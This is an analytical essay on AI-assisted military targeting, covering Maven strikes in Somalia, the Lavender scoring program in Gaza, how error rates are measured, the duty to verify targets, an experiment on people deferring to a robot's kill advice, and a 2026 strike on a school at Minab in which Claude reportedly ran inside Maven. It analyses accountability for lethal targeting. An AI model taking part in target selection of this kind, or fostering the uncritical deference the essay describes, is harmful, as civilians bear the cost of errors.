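Most of the increase was due to more strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so were due to a higher rate of civilian deaths per strike.

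Maven was meant to find more targets faster, but changes to the rules for strikes could have raised both figures without any AI. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted Obama's near-certainty rule there. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

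The timing makes it even harder to separate the causes. The looser rules already covered the last nine months of the "before" period, and troops had Maven unplugged for part of the "after" period. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi acknowledged that this makes a firm conclusion nearly impossible, although the article's headline suggests a firmer one.

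Shabibi's statement that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is better supported. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because the same gaps in the record would hide an improvement.

Even the US military may not have the missing records. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars (2026) and *The Independent* asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Alston had already asked in 2010 for recording equipment that would let investigators reconstruct a killing by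 a robot.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's account of a program called Lavender. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets, according to Progressive Hub's reprint, *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*.

The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. The characteristics reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, says that Lavender recommended 37,000 or more targets in the first six weeks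 of the war. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his home, where the army often bombed him with his family present.

According to an excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), officers knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he would spend about "20 seconds" checking each target, just to make sure it was male. The army knew of no female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check could catch that error, but any civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly flagged would pass it.

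Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military did deny using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, it also said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of each target. By this account, Lavender gave analysts information to work from, not a list of approved targets.

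The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war. Knowing how long the military's reviews took would help settle the matter, but the military has not disclosed this. The officers were anonymous, though, and Wolf uses their story only as an illustration, without assuming it is true.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

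A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 flagged people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly flagged. But a far worse program could have the same error rate.

In a hypothetical territory of one million people, 30,000 are fighters. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 10 per cent of everyone else, which comes to 27,000 fighters and 97,000 non-fighters. About 78 per cent of the 124,000 people flagged are therefore not fighters. Yet the program has sorted 90 per cent of the population correctly, so its makers could honestly call it 90 per cent accurate.

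Those numbers do not describe Lavender. Flagging a tenth of Gaza's non-fighters would have produced more than 200,000 names, so the officers probably meant 10 per cent of the people on the list. But the choice of measure can also make a program look more accurate. If 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were wrongly on the list, the error rate is 0.16 per cent of residents, close to the 0.18 per cent on the SKYNET slides. An army could report the same mistakes as 10 per cent or 0.16 per cent, so a quoted rate means little unless the source says what it is a percentage of. Even careful writers mix the two measures. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in one place for the share of civilians whom a program flags and in another for the share of flagged people who are civilians.

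The 10 per cent error rate also depends on whom the army counted as a Hamas operative. The developers reportedly trained Lavender partly on data about police and civil defence workers, and the army widened its definition of an operative during the war. If the army had labelled a civil defence worker as an operative, flagging that worker would not count as an error, so the share of civilians on the list may have been higher than 10 per cent.

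Andersin concludes that 3,700 people were "unlawfully targeted", on the stated assumption that the army attacked everyone on the list. The figure is not a count of deaths. She also treats every mistake as unlawful, but under the law that depends on whether the attackers did what was feasible to avoid it.

### How far signature strikes are a precedent

Both Lavender, as the officers described it, and signature strikes rely on inferring from patterns of behaviour that someone is a fighter. Heller's objection to treating association as a signature therefore applies to Lavender's use of shared WhatsApp groups, since relatives and journalists also share groups with militants. An army could fairly answer that group membership, like a uniform, is only evidence of a combat role, but the case for attacking then depends entirely on how good the combined evidence is.

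American officials could list their signatures, and Heller could go through them and reject some. There may be no such list for a program that has learned its own criteria. Andersin points out that even its developers may be unable to explain why it recommended one person and not another. Lawyers can then only test its results, which requires knowing who was actually a fighter. Andersin cites a 2021 assessment that found the Israeli military lacked data for teaching its algorithms what is *not* a target.

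Lavender also produced names, phone numbers and home addresses, whereas signature strikes targeted people whose identities were unknown. A name may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because officers used to identify targets by building a case against a particular person. But names should also make mistakes easier to investigate after a strike, and Barak's judgment required such investigations.

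In 2010, Alston was troubled by an American list of some 2,000 names in Afghanistan. Lavender reportedly produced more than eighteen times as many in six weeks. At that rate, people may not have time to examine each case individually, as Barak's conditions require, and the earlier debate offers little guidance on what to do if they don't.

### The duty to verify

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is part of the rule of precautions, applies at every stage of AI-assisted targeting because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. For example, if an army carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target but then bombs from so high up that its pilots cannot tell the factory from civilian ones nearby, they could still bomb the wrong one.

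An army therefore has duties before any analyst sees a name. It must first find out how often the program is wrong, because otherwise nobody can judge whether it is fit to use or whether another safeguard is worth adding. If the error rate is extremely high and analysts do not correct the errors, using the program may amount to an indiscriminate attack. The army must also justify its threshold for flagging people. In another of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people flagged under a strict threshold are real targets, but the program misses half of all the fighters. Lowering the threshold catches more fighters but also puts more civilians on the list.

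The rule requires feasible precautions, not every possible one, and Wolf accepts that armies may weigh the lives a precaution would save against the military disadvantage of taking it. This is the rule's weak point, because the more names a program produces, the more work it takes to check every one properly. An army could then use the volume it has created as an excuse for checking less.

The reported figures make that excuse hard to accept for Lavender. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. About 150 analysts working forty hours a week could have given each name a full hour over the same six weeks. That would be a real burden in wartime, but hardly impossible when the alternative is bombing people in their homes after checking their sex.

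Andersin argues that commanders need enough technical training to know when to distrust a recommendation, and that armies should slow their decisions down and perhaps restrict such software where many civilians are present. She concedes that the law does not say how long a review must last. Wolf doubts that an analyst could retrace a whole calculation involving so many features, especially in the time that military operations usually allow. More realistically, the analyst looks at some of the data and asks whether the result seems right. How many mistakes that catches probably depends on the time available, the analyst's training and working hours, and how easy the program is to understand. Wolf's other option is for the analyst to check something the program has not already used. The check for sex was a very poor check of this kind, and evidence that the person had fought would be much better.

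### Can these tools reduce harm?

Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more mistakes than people, and the record of unaided human judgement in Uruzgan and Takhar is poor. Andersin thinks facial recognition could help confirm a known fighter's identity, and that an army with the technology might even be obliged to use it, although the technology cannot show whether the person is a lawful target. In a shorter Lieber Institute essay, *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she accepts that armies can design decision-support systems to limit civilian harm.

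In 2021 an American drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Nobody can test that claim. Software that spots people could warn a crew about a child they had overlooked, but it would do less for a crew that had seen everyone and misjudged who they were. Kraus also concedes that more efficient targeting could lead to more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

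### Do people overrule bad advice?

The benefits depend partly on whether people reject the software's mistakes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants briefly saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

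When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. People who were less sure of themselves, or who thought the robot more intelligent, deferred to it more often. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

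The experimenters used a memory game with a scripted robot and did not mean to reproduce military procedure. Trained analysts might resist more, particularly if they learned how often the software was wrong, which the participants never learned. But the participants had formed their own judgement before the machine offered one, an advantage that Lavender's reviewers reportedly lacked, and more often than not they still gave it up when the machine disagreed. One American officer who used Maven said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving its conclusions in quick succession.

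## The Iran war and responsibility for AI-assisted strikes, 2025–2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American officers used the Maven Smart System to help plan a major air campaign. The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By comparison, American drones carried out a few hundred strikes in Pakistan over 14 years.

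Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven let staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cut hours or days of work to minutes. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is close to the number struck, but it does not show which sites Claude found and which were already on American lists.

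### The school at Minab

That first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were hurrying to collect their children. The evidence pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which Just Security noted only the United States was known to operate in this war. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), which discusses a UN inquiry into the strike, gives at least 156 civilian deaths. Iran's figure is at least 168, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), while Iranian state media reported at least 175. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

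In 2013 the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 it had its own fence and entrance, according to CNN reporting in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school also had a website, according to Air Force Times. American databases still listed the compound as a military site, and the error began with that old record. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database.

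Central Command officers then created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Futurism. It is less clear what they thought the building was. In a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target, while another knew only that an arms depot in the same area was a target.

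Few people could have caught the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of about 90 per cent to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but officials said it did not. These accounts do not show that Maven recommended the school as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Erfan's headline therefore goes further than the officials, who listed over-reliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staffing cuts.

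If the officials are right, people appear to have supplied the target at Minab and relied on the software to check it. Israeli officers described almost the reverse with Lavender, saying that the software proposed people as targets and officers were supposed to check them.

### What the inquiries and the companies say

The Pentagon has published very little about the strike. President Trump said on 7 March that it was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The government said publicly that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, as Newsweek reported that month in *How Trump's Iran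 war was betrayed by AI*. By comparison, the military published a redacted investigation within seven months after American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran told the Human Rights Council that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It noted that the US government had not answered its requests for information. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission ruled out a stray missile, concluding that American forces had meant to hit the building and that their failure to identify it as a school went "beyond mere negligence". It treated this recklessness as enough to make the attack wilful.

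Lawyers who opposed the strike still found fault with the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. A writer for Opinio Juris called the war crimes analysis unconvincing, but had no doubt that American forces had committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case.

One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack is usually one that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a particular military target, but these missiles hit the building planners had chosen. Another is the mental element, because the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, although the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. The mission's case that the United States broke the duty of precautions is much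 stronger than its case that somebody committed a crime.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Adding them after an accident suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective.

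Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If even the supplier doesn't know, outsiders have to rely on the military's records.

### Who could answer for such a strike

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claimant against the United States would have to show only that the strike was American and broke humanitarian law, not which officer erred or what the software did. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States could reply that its officers made a reasonable mistake, but that is hard to maintain because the school had a website and an American analyst had recorded the changes.

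The main obstacle is finding a court to hear the case. In 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty that Iran had used to sue it at the International Court of Justice, and American judges would probably refuse the case, as they did in *Jaber*. A payment without an admission of legal liability is more likely. The United States agreed to such a payment in 1996, giving $61.8 million to the families after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

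To establish a commander's personal guilt, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander intended to attack civilians or, on the UN mission's wider view, consciously took an unjustified risk of doing so. Superiors can also be guilty if they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes and did nothing, but the prosecutor must first prove that a subordinate committed a crime. An officer who approved a file marked "military" can argue in his defense that he trusted it.

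The people who set the pace and removed the reviewers may have known more about the risk. Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether Hegseth's cuts had helped make the attack possible. Clarke had likewise asked about the people who set up the signature strike programme. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so in practice American authorities would decide whether to prosecute. After the Kunduz strike, they disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime.

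American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which is easier to prove than a war crime. A prosecutor would still need to show that a particular analyst had a duty to correct the record and should have known it was wrong. The analyst in 2019 noticed the change, but later staff worked from a database that did not contain the note, and CNN reported that analysts could not update all the information before the war began. Perhaps none of the people preparing the strike knew about the change, even though the military had recorded it.

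A plaintiff suing Palantir, Maven's supplier, would have to show that a defect in Maven caused the deaths. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that planners using such platforms choose which data to include, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. If Maven could do this but officers had not set it up, the military is mostly at fault. If Maven could not, Palantir can argue that nobody ordered this function. To establish criminal complicity, a prosecutor would have to prove at least that the company knew it was helping to commit a crime.

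American courts also protect military suppliers. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the warship's computerised air-defence system, Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. The same reasoning would probably protect Palantir and Anthropic.

A state that knowingly helps another break international law can be responsible for that help. The best recent test of this was the *Jaber* case, which arose from the 2012 strike at Khashamir. Relatives of the dead asked German courts to make the German government act against the use of Ramstein, an American air base in Germany that relayed signals between drone operators and their aircraft. A court in Münster partly agreed in 2019, but a higher court reversed its judgment the next year.

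On 15 July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international law. The judges found no such danger because they considered the American view of who was a lawful target in Yemen defensible.

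The ruling would be hard to apply to the Minab strike. Navy ships can launch Tomahawks without an ally's airfield, so a claimant would first have to find a connection to the ally. A single mistaken strike is also not systematic, although a practice of bombing from unchecked records might be. A government could not excuse that practice as a defensible reading of the law, because nobody argues that a working school is a lawful target. Allies that supply bases or data for another such campaign would also find it harder to say they had not known of the problem.

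### Alston's list applied to Minab

Readers can compare Alston's 2010 list of what governments should disclose with what is public about the strike. Most of the public detail comes from anonymous officials.

| What Alston wanted disclosed | Official statements | Leaks and outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A general claim that all targets in Iran were legitimate military ones | None that sets out the government's reasoning |
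| Criteria for direct participation | Not relevant to a building | Not relevant to a building |
| Basis for selecting the target | None for the school | An old database entry for a military compound |
| Safeguards | None for the school | No civilian-harm review; staff expected Maven to flag old data |
| Investigation and prosecution | An investigation is under way | A report that has been nearly complete for months |
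| Target and outcome | The attack "correlated" with strikes on a nearby base | A school, with at least 156 dead |

Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress asked for the Pentagon's findings in July. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law is not suited to giving the public a clear answer immediately after an attack that kills civilians. That is a fair warning about the first days, but nine months later the main thing missing is the military's own account of the facts.

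### Where the precedent fits badly

The targeted killing debate was largely about whether a man was a fighter, whether he had stopped being one, and whether soldiers could have captured him. These questions don't help determine whether an attacker may strike a building such as a school, which depends on whether the enemy is using it for military purposes. The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* notes that an attacker in doubt must presume that a site is civilian.

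A building is also much easier to check than a person. Anyone with a recent satellite image could have seen the playground at Minab, while no public source could have shown whether a stranger in a Pakistani truck belonged to al-Qaeda. The danger with buildings is that a correct entry goes out of date, so an army needs to know when someone last checked each site. Lavender's error rate, by contrast, concerned whether officers had identified the right people in the first place.

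The Iran war also differs from the campaign against al-Qaeda because it is a war between states. Lawyers argued for years over whether the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Two states bombing each other are clearly in one, although the Opinio Juris writer considers the attack on Iran itself an act of aggression. War between states also involves long lists of fixed targets, prepared years ahead and struck within days.

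A closer precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but their databases still showed the embassy at its former address. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. No AI was involved, which suggests that the basic failure at Minab is older than Maven. Maven may have added speed and a false sense that targets were being checked.

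### Remedies and objections

One response by the military has been to look to more AI to close the gaps that the Minab inquiry exposed, according to The Decoder, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*. This is sensible for buildings. Semafor points out that human reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with earlier ones, and software can make that comparison for thousands of sites. This comparison would also be the kind of independent check that Wolf recommends.

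But software cannot read notes in databases it is not connected to, so the military would have to connect its databases first. Reviewers might also rely on the new check, as some reportedly relied on the old one. Central Command would need to test how many outdated entries the software misses and tell its officers the result.

The other obvious step is to rebuild the civilian-harm teams. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war against a country like China. His doubt has some basis, because even Central Command's original team of ten, working around the clock, could have given each of the first day's 1,000 targets only about 14 minutes of one person's time. But the school had been recognisable as a school for at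 least eight years, and a small team could have worked through the target list before the war.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) discuss what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Such questions could fill some of the gaps in Alston's list, provided officials answer them publicly.

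The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill goes further, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, and would make the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, to mission planning. Tools like Maven would then fall under the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But people did exercise judgement at Minab, with bad information and little time. A rule on how recently somebody must have verified a target would address that failure more directly.

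Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, wants armed forces to halt AI target recommendations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning from critics at a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace human checking. A halt would slow target production, which matters if they are right. Minab does not support the proposal well, because the school seems to have come from an old database rather than a machine's recommendation. A halt might also remove software that could have spotted the mistake. The case for a halt is stronger for systems like Lavender, which infer from weak evidence that a person is a fighter.

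International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Governments gave a group of experts until November 2026, when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons holds its review conference in Geneva, to draft elements of an agreement on them. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its mandate covers only autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender. Even a strict treaty within that mandate would not have applied to the strike on Minab, because officers chose the coordinates and people launched the missiles.
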